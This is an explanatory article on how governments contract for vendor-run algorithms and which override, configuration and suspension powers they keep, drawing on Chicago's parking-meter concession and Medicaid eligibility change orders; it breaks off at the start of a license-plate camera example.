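# Public procurement contracts and override authority over vendor-run algorithms

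## How governments buy algorithms, and what can be overridden

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. It covers school buses and printer paper, as well as software that scores benefit claims, flags suspected crime, bills for water and routes buses. The supplier often keeps running the software after the sale, on its own servers and with its own engineers. A *vendor-run algorithm* is one that makes, scores or steers public decisions while a private company operates, hosts or maintains it.

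When a government agency uses an algorithm run by a vendor, the two divide a job that used to be done in one place. A benefits agency is accountable to the public for who gets paid, but the vendor may be the only one able to change the program that is delaying a payment. Their contract largely determines who can change, overrule, stop and inspect the software, and who pays for its mistakes.

*Overriding* such a system means replacing its output, or the output it would produce, with a decision by someone authorized to make it. The word covers at least four separate powers, and an agency that holds one may lack the others. Which powers it holds depends a good deal on how it bought the software.

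### How the software gets in

The textbook way for a government to buy an algorithm is a competitive tender. An agency describes what it needs in a request for proposals, vendors respond in writing, officials score the responses, and the agency negotiates a contract with the winner. Agencies buy AI systems through the same procedure as elevators and printers, according to *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), a report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group. A government has its best chance to make demands during a tender, because vendors are still competing for the work. Tenders are also slow. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, that a new federal contract can take two years to award (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026).

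Agencies therefore look for shorter routes. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, describe two that states use. An agency can claim an exemption from competition, either for an emergency or for a sole-source purchase, in which it deals with only one vendor. It can also use *cooperative purchasing*, which means buying under a contract that another government has already negotiated.

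American states buy cooperatively mainly through NASPO ValuePoint, a program of the National Association of State Procurement Officials. A lead state runs one tender and signs a master agreement with each winner. Another state then signs a *participating addendum*, which adopts the master agreement, adds that state's own terms and lists who may buy. After that, an eligible city or school district can place an order without holding its own tender. Utah led the tender for the program's newest cloud and software contracts and chose 58 suppliers. The start date for work under those contracts is September 16, 2026, according to NASPO ValuePoint's *Cloud & Software Solutions* page.

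An agency that buys under somebody else's contract saves time but has less control over the terms. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted AI to help local communities plan for natural disasters, but they could not meet their deadlines with a new contract, so they ordered under an existing one. They told GAO that the contract's terms did not let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

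Many purchases involve even less paperwork. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about how their cities obtain AI. The researchers began with contacts in four cities and found other interviewees through introductions. They recorded 23 hours of interviews between December 2023 and June 2024, coded them by theme, and compared them with the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates. A preprint based on 18 interviewees, *Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, appeared in November 2024. The final paper appeared in June 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

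The widest gap the interviewees described comes from spending thresholds. City rules let employees spend up to a set amount at their own discretion with a government-issued purchasing card. One procurement director explained that thresholds exist to "triage risk", on the assumption that the most expensive projects are the riskiest. That assumption is sensible for trucks but works badly for software, because a free transcription tool can send residents' private information to a vendor as easily as an expensive one. An IT director in the study recalled an employee who had used a tool with that risk. Another city ran a generative AI pilot for $5.

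Gifts escape review for the same reason. In 2018 the public learned that police in New Orleans had been using predictive policing software donated by the data company Palantir. Because no money changed hands, the city council never debated or voted on the deal, and council members did not know about the partnership, according to *Want Accountable AI in Government* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025). Vendors have since adopted near-zero prices as a sales strategy. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central buying agency, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would supply their tools to agencies for $1 each, according to Tech Policy Press' *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement*. Sometimes employees start using a tool before their government has a contract for it. So many city employees in Fresno, California, were using ChatGPT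 that OpenAI told the city to pay for an enterprise subscription or stop, Fresnoland (2026) reported.

Governments can also acquire AI in products they buy for other purposes. The GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a customer-service chatbot for which the agency had set no requirement. A city may also be unable to refuse AI features added to products already under contract. Two interviewees in the city study said vendors had refused to let them opt out of new AI features, and six had struggled to disable AI features in software their offices depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but a payroll system would be much harder to give up.

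Some buyers now try to catch these additions. GovRAMP, which vets cloud products for state and local governments, notifies participating agencies when generative AI enters a product's data boundary, according to its director in StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026). California has moved the duty to disclose generative AI to the bidder or contractor, and the agency's chief information officer must carry out a risk assessment when notified, according to the California Department of General Services' *2025 Summary of GenAI Changes* (2025).

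Cities differ in whether anyone reviews a purchase. In one of the seven cities, every employee who wants new software must first open a ticket with the IT department. In another, departments such as the police buy software on their own, and IT may only learn of it later. Three cities had set up a separate AI review, which can cover free tools as well as expensive ones. But the reviewers could not always reject a purchase, and Johnson and colleagues heard of many that went ahead after the vendor had failed to meet the city's own standards.

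Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities outside the formal tender process. They relied on nineteen interviews and did not count purchases, so they cannot establish what proportion does. Ten of the interviewees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, a skew the researchers acknowledge. The study is much better evidence of how purchases escape review, because employees of different cities described the same gaps and the researchers could look up each city's spending thresholds.

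### Which document wins

A government technology contract usually consists of several documents. It has a master agreement with the general terms and an order form or statement of work for the particular purchase, and it may also include the original tender, the vendor's response and a participating addendum. The order form may refer in small print to terms of service on the vendor's website. These documents can contradict one another. For example, a master agreement might forbid the vendor to train its models on city data while the online terms permit it. An *order-of-precedence clause* ranks the documents, so that the higher-ranked one applies when two conflict.

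In Iowa's 2022 *Participating Addendum* with Kyndryl, a computing-infrastructure company, under NASPO ValuePoint, the state's own addendum takes precedence, followed by the master agreement, Utah's tender and the vendor's answer to the tender. The addendum also excludes all other terms, including any on Kyndryl's website or in its quotations. This exclusion is useful because a vendor can change its website at any time.

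Iowa's addendum with the IT company Unisys, under the same NASPO ValuePoint program, goes further by adding terms on AI. Unisys must get written approval from the purchasing body before using AI in the service, have a person evaluate AI output before finalizing it, and provide human-run alternatives where the AI falls short. But a purchasing body may agree to conflicting terms in its own purchase order, and those terms then override the addendum for that order. An Iowa county that signed a vendor's order form without reading it closely could give away the approval right that the state had negotiated.

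When an employee pays by purchasing card, the only contract terms are the vendor's unmodified terms of use, so any model clauses the city has drafted have no effect on that purchase. Cities using formal contracts often had to sign before they could use the software. Once harms appeared, three of the employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed regretted the terms they had negotiated. Staff in one city had trouble reaching a vendor and discovered that their contract entitled them to five support calls.

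### Four powers in one benefits office

Suppose a city called Marlow rents a program that scores applications for emergency rent assistance from 0 to 100. A score above 70 freezes the payment and sends the file to a fraud investigator. The vendor hosts the program and updates it every month.

A *case override* is an official's power to reverse the software's result for one person or event. For example, a caseworker sees that the program counted a woman's brother's wages as hers when it gave her a score of 82, and releases the money. The override doesn't change how the program treats other applicants who share a lease with a brother.

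To help that applicant, somebody has to correct the rule that matches wages to people, or perhaps raise the cutoff from 70 to 85. The power to set thresholds, rules, data sharing and updates inside the software is *configuration authority*. Marlow may have a settings page for this. If not, it will need a *change order*, a priced amendment to the signed contract under which the vendor alters the system. The program will keep freezing payments while the two sides discuss the price.

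Then one Monday a faulty update makes the program freeze half of all payments. Marlow's benefits director wants it off by noon without cancelling the five-year contract. The director needs a *suspension right*, a contractual right to stop using the system at once without ending the contract. A real agreement between the City of Everett, Washington, and its vendor Govstream includes this right. Govstream must immediately discontinue an AI feature when the city asks. Separately, if Everett decides that a feature breaks the agreed requirements, Govstream has 30 days to assess and resolve the problem. Marlow will also need a *fallback*, the manual or older process that takes over when the system stops, and staff who still know how to assess a rent claim by hand.

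Some months later, the police ask for the scores to find people committing other kinds of fraud. The dispute is now over whether the city may use the scores for this purpose at all, not over an individual result, a threshold, or whether to turn the program off. Marlow's council could forbid this use. The vendor could too, if the contract includes a *use restriction*, which is a vendor's limit on what the government may do with the product. The council might well favor the use while the vendor opposes it.

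A government can hold one of these powers without holding the others. Marlow's caseworkers could reverse hundreds of frozen payments a month, but the city had no say over the rule that froze them. Loose drafting can obscure the difference, as it does in Iowa's terms with Unisys. The clause on "human vetting" of AI output gives no Iowa official the power to reverse anything, because the human works for Unisys, even though the phrase sounds like a case override. If the contract documents assign a power to nobody, it falls to whoever holds the *residual control right*, the right to decide whatever the contract does not settle.

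### What state contracts contain

Kim and Kesari divided 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida into 3,771 provisions and sorted the provisions by subject. Their count gives a rough idea of how much contracts settle.

| Category | Examples | Share of provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | force majeure, indemnification | 77% |
| Transparency | audit rights, reporting obligations | 5.3% |
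| Cybersecurity | encryption, breach notification, access controls | 3.0% |
| Fairness and accountability | non-discrimination, bias testing | 2.4% |

The decimals in these shares deserve little weight. The shares add up to about 88%, and Kim and Kesari do not describe the rest. Beyond giving examples, they do not explain how they sorted the clauses, including whether people or a program read them, how often two readers agreed, or where they put clauses that covered two subjects. They call the research ongoing and refer to "thousands of state AI contracts", although they classified 215.

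If 2.4% of the 3,771 provisions concern fairness and accountability, there are about 90 of them, and they can appear in at most about 90 contracts. At least 120 or so of the 215 contracts therefore have no such provision of their own. Some may inherit one from another document in the stack, such as a master agreement, but Kim and Kesari do not explain how they treated such cases.

The share of provisions is also a poor measure of control, because a single sentence can create a suspension right. A contract with a hundred clauses, including one excellent audit right, would score 1% for transparency. The label "boilerplate" is misleading too, since it includes indemnification, one party's promise to cover the other's losses from specified claims, which can determine who pays when the software harms someone. Kim and Kesari report no category for case overrides, configuration authority or suspension,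 so clauses on those powers could be in the 77%, in the undescribed remainder, or absent. Counting clauses also doesn't show whether an official ever used one.

Kim and Kesari take their figures on contract length and purchase route from a larger set, the 621 state contracts that EPIC had gathered by 2023. The average contract there ran for seven years, and some ran for ten or more. States had negotiated more than four in five through NASPO ValuePoint. EPIC found the contracts through records requests in 27 states and the District of Columbia, searches of state contracting databases, and conversations with agency staff and legal aid groups. A cooperative contract in a public database is far easier to find this way than a donation or a card payment, so the true share of cooperative purchases is probably lower. Even if it is much lower, a lead state's drafting would still affect many other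 states' contracts. If Utah omits a suspension right from a master agreement, every state that adopts the agreement unchanged also lacks that right. Kim and Kesari point out that reopening core terms partway through a contract is costly and legally complex.

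## Who decides what the contract leaves open

Even with another month to work on the rent-assistance contract, Marlow's lawyers might not have foreseen the update that froze half of all payments. People who draft a five-year software contract cannot foresee every faulty update, new rent law or police request. Writing a clause for each event they do foresee takes time and money. Some important matters, such as whether an engineer tested an update carefully, are also hard to define in terms a judge could later check. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an *incomplete contract*.

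Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, separate the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights that cover everything else. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and later wants more. If the contract has no provision for a second print run, whoever owns the printing press decides whether there will be one. The two firms will probably reach a deal, but because the printer can refuse, it can charge more than it could if the publisher owned the press.

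Like the printer, a vendor that hosts its own program decides what the contract leaves open. If Marlow's contract has no rule on who may change how the program matches wages to people, the vendor decides, because it controls the code and the servers. But the vendor may not control everything. Grossman and Hart compare insurance agents who own their client lists with agents whose insurer owns the list. Like an agent who owns the list, a city that can take its claim records elsewhere has some bargaining power.

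Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as the power to exclude people from an asset. An employer who owns the asset can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, while a customer who buys a service can only "fire" the whole firm. Marlow cannot remove the engineer whose updates keep failing without dropping the vendor and losing both the program and everyone who understands it.

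Ownership also affects who invests. In Hart and Moore's example, a yacht's chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to a tycoon who charters the boat. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later split the 240 with the skipper and the tycoon. The chef's share is only 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef gets 120 and does learn it. A city has a similar reason to spend too little on training staff to use a program if the program's owner can claim part of the benefit when the contract is renewed. The effect is probably weaker for cities, since Hart and Moore rule out long-term contracts and cities routinely sign them.

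### When a vendor cuts costs

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, use residual control to explain when a government should run a service itself. In their model, a government and a manager agree on a basic service at a fixed price. The manager can work on two things the contract does not cover. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. Effort *i* on improving the service adds *β(i)*, net of the cost of providing the improvement. Both sides can observe these amounts but cannot prove them in court, and neither kind of change breaches the contract.

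Any change needs the approval of whoever owns the facility. A private contractor who owns it can cut costs without asking and keep the whole saving. To get paid for a better service, the contractor has to bargain with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain evenly. The contractor therefore maximizes

*c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*

whereas the best outcome for society maximizes

*c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*.

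The contractor ignores *b(e)*, the harm from cutting costs, and counts only half the value of improvements. A public employee takes the harm into account because the government must approve the cut, but gets only a fraction *λ/2* of the net gain from any idea, where *λ* runs from 0 for someone easily replaced to 1 for someone irreplaceable. As a result, public employees in the model put too little effort into both cutting costs and making improvements.

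Suppose, ignoring improvements for now, that effort *e* saves the contractor *c = 20√e* and reduces quality for the public by *b = 15√e*. One more unit of effort saves the contractor 10/√e and costs 1, so the contractor stops at *e* = 100. The contractor then saves 200 for an effort of 100, a gain of 100. The public loses 150 in quality, so society is 50 worse off.

| Who chooses the effort | Effort | Cost saved | Quality lost | Net result for society |
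|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private contractor | 100 | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| Irreplaceable public employee | 1.56 | 25 | 18.75 | 4.69 |
| Someone choosing for society | 6.25 | 50 | 37.5 | 6.25 |

(Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from each extra unit of effort never shrinks. Here it does shrink, but the best choices come out the same way.)

Paying the contractor to reverse the cut wouldn't solve the problem. By then the contractor has already made the effort, so reversing the cut would give up 200 in savings to avoid 150 in harm, and no payment would make both sides better off. A competitive tender wouldn't solve it either. It may force the contractor to pass on some of its gain through a lower price, but that only moves money between the two sides.

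Counting improvements can reverse the ranking. Suppose that *β = 30√i* and that the public employee is fairly easy to replace, with *λ* = ½. After subtracting effort, the contractor's improvements are worth about 169 and the employee's about 98. Including the effects of cost cutting, the totals are about 119 for the contractor and 101 for the employee, so contracting out is better overall even though the contractor still cuts costs too much.

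More generally, in the model, private provision is better when cutting costs does little harm to quality, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives. Hart and colleagues favor private garbage collection for the first reason. They also favor private weapons makers, because a government can write performance requirements for a weapon and has a lot to gain from better designs. They argue against private prisons, especially maximum-security ones, because it is hard to specify in a contract when guards may use force. Competition strengthens the case for private provision if the people using the service can judge its quality and switch, but people applying to Marlow for rent assistance cannot take their claims to another city.

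Software fits this model imperfectly. A prison contractor in the model has one customer, but a software vendor can sell an improvement to dozens of governments, so it has more reason to make one. Software can also log every decision, so a contract can limit error rates and processing times, while similar limits on a prison guard's conduct would be difficult to define. Both points favor buying from a vendor. But the model assumes that the government can see quality falling. A benefits agency may not notice, because some people who are wrongly refused help give up, and a vendor may treat the workings of its program as a trade secret.

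A less formal argument in Hart and colleagues' paper may matter most for public software. They imagine a government that contracts out its foreign policy and has to pay the contractor to change course whenever it changes its mind about a country. They suggest that a government may want to own an asset simply to avoid such payments. Benefit rules change less often than diplomacy, but each time a legislature rewrites them, the government may have to pay for another change order.

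### The right to overrule and the knowledge to do it

Even a government that keeps every decision right may not control the decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what gets decided. In their model a principal can always overrule an agent, but first has to find out which project is best. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. When only the agent knows, the principal accepts the agent's recommendation, which on average yields a share *α* of what the principal's own favorite would have yielded. The principal's expected payoff is

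*EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)*

where *B* is the value of the principal's favorite project and *g(E)* is the cost of becoming informed.

The second term is the rubber stamp. An uninformed principal is right to approve the agent's recommendation, since a blind choice could be worse. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority toward the agent, including overload and urgency, which are both common in a benefits office.

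Suppose a Marlow caseworker may release any frozen payment but has time to investigate only one in ten. Her authority is formal for all of them but real only for those she investigates. A score of 82 without an explanation makes this worse, because she can't tell whether it reflects a forged lease or a brother's wages. Telling her to overrule the program more often would not help much, since she would be guessing. She needs the reasons for the score and time to check them.

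The comparison is limited because the agent in the theory is a person, who works less hard at finding good projects if a boss is likely to overrule them. A program has no motivation that overruling could weaken, though its vendor may lose interest in improving scores that officials ignore.

### Can a government sign its power away?

Courts have long limited what public bodies can promise. English lawyers call this the rule against *fettering discretion*. In *Ayr Harbour Trustees v Oswald* (1883), a Scottish case, harbor trustees were taking a man's land under statutory powers. They offered to promise never to build on it, which would have reduced the compensation they owed him. The House of Lords held that the trustees could not bind themselves and their successors in this way. In *The Amphitrite* (1921), British officials had promised Swedish shipowners in wartime that their ship could leave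 port, then refused to let it go. The judge rejected the owners' claim for damages because the government could not contract away its freedom of action on matters of national welfare, but he accepted that ordinary commercial contracts do bind it.

American courts reached a similar position through the *reserved powers* doctrine. Mississippi granted a company a 25-year lottery charter in 1867 and banned lotteries soon afterward. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court upheld the ban, holding that no legislature can bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. Under the related *unmistakability* doctrine, judges do not read a contract as surrendering a sovereign power unless it does so in unmistakable terms.

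These doctrines do not always protect the government from owing damages when it uses its powers. In the 1980s, federal regulators encouraged investors and healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising favorable accounting treatment. Congress withdrew that treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. The lead opinion reasoned that paying damages would leave Congress free to regulate.

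Other rules limit who may make the decision. Under the *private nondelegation* doctrine, a legislature may not hand government power to private parties. The Supreme Court relied on it in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) to strike down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. A private body may still assist. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone subsidy program that a private company helps run, because the federal agency keeps the final decision. Federal agencies also may not contract out *inherently governmental functions*, which are so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them, but contractors may gather facts and recommend options. This federal rule does not bind cities or states.

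A vendor's score will usually pass such tests if an official has the right to reject it. But that right is only what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority. Marlow's caseworker has the final decision on all ten payments, though she has time to look at only one.

### Chicago's parking meters

Chicago's parking-meter concession is a good test of these limits, although it involves pay boxes rather than a scoring program. The city kept control of the settings, a private company runs the system, and the contract puts a price on changing them. The city announced the deal and first revealed its details on December 2, 2008, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *An Analysis of the Lease of the City's Parking Meters* (2009). The council approved it two days later, 40 to 5. Chicago Parking Meters LLC paid $1,156,500,000 for 75 years of revenue from about 36,000 meters.

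Formally, the city gave up little authority. It can add and remove metered spaces and set rates, hours and fines. In 2012 the inspector general published a plain-language guide, the *Description of City's Reserved Powers Under the Parking Meter Concession*, to show council members which parts of parking policy they still controlled. But using those powers can be expensive. The Illinois Appellate Court's *Independent Voters of Illinois Independent Precinct Organization v. Ahmad* (2014) sets out the main payments.

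| What the city does | When it owes the company |
|---|---|
| Closes metered spaces for street repairs, snow or construction | Every quarter, for the company's losses |
| Opens a public garage within a mile of a meter | If the garage charges less than three times the highest meter rate in the area |
| Lowers parking fines | If they fall below ten times the hourly meter rate |
| Lets exempt drivers, such as disabled people, park | If the company's losses exceed 6% of annual meter revenue |
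| Uses its powers in another way that materially lowers the concession's value | Whenever the other payments do not fully cover the loss |

If compensation under the last row exceeds a quarter of the system's value, the company can also end the agreement and collect the full market value of the remaining years.

A taxpayer and a voters' group sued, arguing that the payments unlawfully "chilled" the city's police power, its authority to regulate for public health, safety and welfare. The judges disagreed because the question was whether the agreement *prevented* the city from using its powers, and it expressly reserved them. The court wrote that the city "preserved its police power, although at a cost." The judges rejected the unmistakability argument for the same reason, since the city had surrendered nothing. They also did not object to the length of the deal, because the law treats a city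 council as one continuing body whose contracts outlast its members.

The judges' treatment of the evidence is less convincing. They took the city's large compensation payments as proof that it was still using its powers. But the city pays only for changes it goes ahead with, so if planners drop a bus lane because the compensation would be too high, there is no payment to count. The plaintiffs did not document a case like that. Their one example was a bus project that the city had abandoned, and its federal grant had required a long-term meter concession. They also challenged the whole agreement. A plaintiff with better records and a narrower complaint might do better, but would still have to overcome the express reservation of powers.

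The City of Chicago made a stronger defense in a 2009 statement, where it correctly pointed out that removing a meter had always cost it money. Before the deal, removing a meter that earned $3,000 a year cost the city $3,000 a year in lost revenue, and afterward it should cost about the same in compensation. But the city took 75 years of revenue up front and set aside $325 million of it to support budgets through 2012, so later councils have to find the compensation without the meter income that used to offset it.

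The amounts are large enough to affect decisions. Payments for meters taken out of service came to nearly $27 million in 2012, and compensation raises the cost of replacing parking with bus or bike lanes, according to SSTI's *Chicago parking concession big win for investors, hard on curb management* (2019). When the city renegotiated in 2013, it got lower payments and free Sunday parking outside the center, and accepted longer paid hours during the week in some areas. The city could have made Sundays free on its own, but it would have had to pay compensation.

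Critics usually attack the sale price. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory on the City's Monitoring of Concessionaire MWBE Compliance* (2024), the inspector general estimated that the city received $974 million less than the lease was worth, and a 2022 audit found that the company had already recovered its whole investment plus $502.5 million, with 61 years left on the lease. A better price would have made the compensation easier to afford, but the clauses requiring it could have been the same.

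The same pressure returned in 2026, when the company wanted to sell the concession to the investment firm Stonepeak. Kwon and Turtinen (2026) reported in *Chicago parking meter vote expected Friday* that the council had to approve the transfer by September 30, and that officials warned missing the deadline could expose the city to millions of dollars in arbitration costs. The council approved the $2.53 billion deal 46 to 3 on September 29. In return, the city gets $75 million and 5% of annual profits, as Talamonti (2026) reported in *Chicago council approves parking meter sale*. The approval right was therefore worth something, even though withholding approval would have been risky.

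Suppose Marlow's contract lets the city suspend its scoring program at any time but requires it to pay the vendor $40,000 for each day the program is off. A court might well refuse to enforce a promise never to suspend the program. It would be much less likely to strike out the daily charge, because Marlow would still have the power to suspend the program. The law gives a city little protection against a charge its officials are unwilling to pay, so Marlow has to negotiate the amount before it signs.

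## Who sets and changes the rules inside the software

A city that rents software often has to pay to change one of the software's rules, much as Chicago has to pay when it removes a parking meter. The city then has to wait for the vendor to make the change.

Suppose Marlow's council decides that the city should no longer count the wages of relatives who live with the applicant when it assesses rent-assistance claims. The ordinance takes effect on July 1, but the software will keep counting those wages until one of the vendor's engineers rewrites the rule. The city can lose control of the decision at any step between the ordinance and that rewrite.

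| Step | Who does it | How the city can lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Write the requirement | City | Staff forget relatives who pay part of the rent, so a programmer decides how to treat them |
| Price the change order | Vendor | The city can't check the estimate and settles for a smaller change |
| Approve and schedule it | City | A yearly limit on hours forces the city to put off another change |
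| Write the code | Vendor | The old rule keeps deciding claims in the meantime |
| Test it | Both | Nobody tries it on unusual households |
| Release it | Vendor | A later update brings back the old rule or alters a setting without notice |

### Change orders in Medicaid

The best-documented delays are in Medicaid, the joint federal-state health insurance program for Americans with low incomes or disabilities. States use computer systems to determine who qualifies. Twenty-five states have awarded the consulting firm Deloitte contracts for these systems, worth at least $6 billion in total, according to *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*, a 2024 investigation by KFF Health News.

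Deloitte points out that the states own the systems and direct how they operate. Ownership should give the states the right to decide whatever their contracts leave open, but a state whose own staff cannot change the code still depends on the contractor. NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (July 2026) reports that Michigan's auditor general found in 2010 that the state could not run its system independently because the contractor had not passed on the necessary skills. Michigan says it can now run the system without the contractor. Its latest contract with Deloitte, worth $197.4 million, runs until 2030.

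States usually get a limited number of hours or updates a year for software changes. Florida sets aside 12,600 hours. In 2023, two advocacy groups sued the state, alleging that its notices did not explain why people were losing coverage, and the state asked Deloitte to estimate the work needed to change them. Deloitte estimated roughly 28,000 hours, which would have required a contract amendment and more money. A Deloitte managing director acknowledged at trial that extra hours mean more revenue for the company. Deloitte later offered a narrower version that would take 12,000 hours, still 95% of the year's allowance.

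A Kentucky case shows that overriding a single decision can be much faster than changing the software's rules. Beverly Likens lost her coverage in June 2023, partly because of a system error that also blocked her new online application. A lawyer helped her get her benefits back quickly, but the state did not fix the underlying problem until April 2024. The change order cost $522,455 for more than 3,500 hours of work, or a little under $150 an hour.

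While they wait, caseworkers use manual workarounds. Texas had 45 of them in 2023, and one was nearly 14 years old. Workarounds let caseworkers keep issuing benefits, but the more complicated ones slow down every application that needs them, and new caseworkers have to learn them all.

A lot of money depends on whether a problem counts as a defect or a change. Deloitte says it fixes defects without a change request. But when Michigan's system was putting some people with disabilities into a limited family-planning program instead of full Medicaid, the state submitted a change request, and Deloitte's fix went live in January 2025. A state spokesperson told the reporters that the purpose of the change was "not to correct system errors." Kentucky likewise described its half-million-dollar repair as addressing a system limitation.

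These descriptions could be accurate even if the programs were making wrong decisions, because a defect is a departure from what the contract asked for. If a state specifies hundreds of rules but forgets one kind of household, a program that mishandles that household may be working as specified, and the state will probably have to pay. The state would have a better argument if the contract also required the program to apply Medicaid law correctly, though the vendor would charge more for taking on that risk.

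An agency and its vendor can agree on a rule and still disagree about how the software applied it. In 2022 federal regulators approved Florida's plan to cover mothers for 12 months after giving birth instead of two. A state employee testified that officials discovered in April 2023 that the system had gone back to two months. Deloitte's witness denied that this was a defect and said the company had fixed it without charge. He then said that a separate defect, which stopped some historical data from loading, might have caused mothers to lose coverage, but he did not know how many.

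Tennessee has the largest change-order budget that KFF Health News describes. The maximum it could pay Deloitte for change orders rose from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years. State officials say they do not pay to fix vendor errors, and attribute the increase to modernization and new federal requirements during the pandemic. The state may have spent much less than the maximum.

In 2020, enrollees in TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, sued its director after a new system built by Deloitte went live in March 2019. Deloitte was not a defendant. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had violated federal law and the Constitution. The judge wrote in the U.S. District Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits they are owed. The judge also found that TennCare "sat on its hands for months"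 before fixing system-wide errors that had wrongly ended disabled people's coverage, as quoted in the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*. The state was legally responsible for the errors, although it relied on a contractor to repair them.

KFF Health News has good evidence for particular delays and prices, since much of it comes from contracts, change requests and sworn testimony. The investigation does not show that Deloitte is worse than other vendors, or than a state running its own system, because it does not compare their error rates. Deloitte also says it is often not the cause of a delay, and the states' own approval procedures do take months in some cases.

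### The work requirements due in January 2027

The same systems must now handle the biggest changes to Medicaid in years. A federal law signed in July 2025 requires many adults to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering unless they qualify for an exemption. The requirement applies in 42 states and the District of Columbia, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. States must also recheck these adults' eligibility twice a year instead of once. The systems need new rules, data sources and notices. *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* (KFF Health News, March 2026) gives the prices that vendors quoted or charged in five states.

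| State | Vendor | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Accenture | Work requirements and other Medicaid changes | about $20.3 million |
| Illinois | Deloitte | Mostly changes under the new law | at least $12 million |
| Wisconsin | Deloitte | Two Medicaid changes and two food-aid changes | about $10 million |
| Vermont | Optum | Evaluating and adding new coverage restrictions | about $1.8 million |
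| Kentucky | Deloitte | Initial changes, which the state approved as an emergency | $1.6 million |

The jobs differ too much for these prices to show which vendor is cheapest. Iowa's price is the most informative because it can be compared with an earlier estimate. In March 2025, when state lawmakers wanted their own work requirements, Accenture estimated that verifying work would cost up to $7 million. By July, the federal law had added further changes and the estimate had nearly tripled.

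The federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing a Medicaid eligibility system and 75% of the cost of running it. If all of Iowa's changes qualified for the higher rate, the state would pay about $2 million of the $20.3 million. This funding makes expensive changes affordable for states, but it probably gives them less reason to bargain with vendors, because at the 90% rate a state that negotiates $1 million off the price saves only $100,000.

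The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing GAO, reported that Georgia's earlier work requirement program spent more than $54 million on administration from 2021 to early 2025, twice what it spent on medical care, and that almost all of the administrative money went to changes to the eligibility system.

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, announced that ten vendors, including Deloitte, Accenture and Optum, had pledged discounts and free services worth $600 million. States had estimated that the necessary systems would cost them $3 million to $10 million each, according to Fierce Healthcare's *10 Medicaid vendors pledge $600M in discounted, free services*. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 43 systems at $10 million each would cost $430 million, less than the promised savings. The pledge may cover more than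 the initial setup, but outsiders cannot tell what the states are saving without the vendors' undiscounted prices. In Vermont, Optum's discount applied to a separate module that the state could not use without moving to a new system.

Some states were not ready for Medicaid work requirements despite the funding. At the end of October, Louisiana still did not know how to verify school enrollment, and Missouri had no automatic way to check for medical conditions that prevent people from working, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *States Not Ready for Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). Without an automatic check, patients in Missouri have to prove their conditions themselves.

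In November CMS gave states the option to delay enforcing Medicaid work requirements for six months. Through June 30, 2027, states that choose the delay must still check whether people meet the requirements, but they can wait to deny or end coverage, according to KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). In 2023 federal officials made some states pause terminations because of system errors, but this delay is voluntary. States have until December 11 to decide. By late November about a dozen had said they would use the delay, while Iowa, which had planned to start on December 1, said it would not, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026).

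The extra time lets states test the new rules on real cases before anyone loses coverage. The food-aid program, SNAP, shows what can happen otherwise. After the same law tightened SNAP's work rules, participation in Arizona fell by about half, and officials there blamed the state's struggles to put the new requirements in place.

### License-plate searches in Mountain View

A Medicaid agency waiting for a change order knows which rule it wants to change, but the police in Mountain View, California, did not know that their software's rule differed from the one they had adopted.

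Mountain View had rented cameras from Flock Safety, a company whose systems photograph passing cars and record their license plates. Police elsewhere can search a city's records if the sharing settings allow it. California law bars sharing the data with agencies outside the state, and the city's policy required its police chief or a designee to approve access for each California agency.

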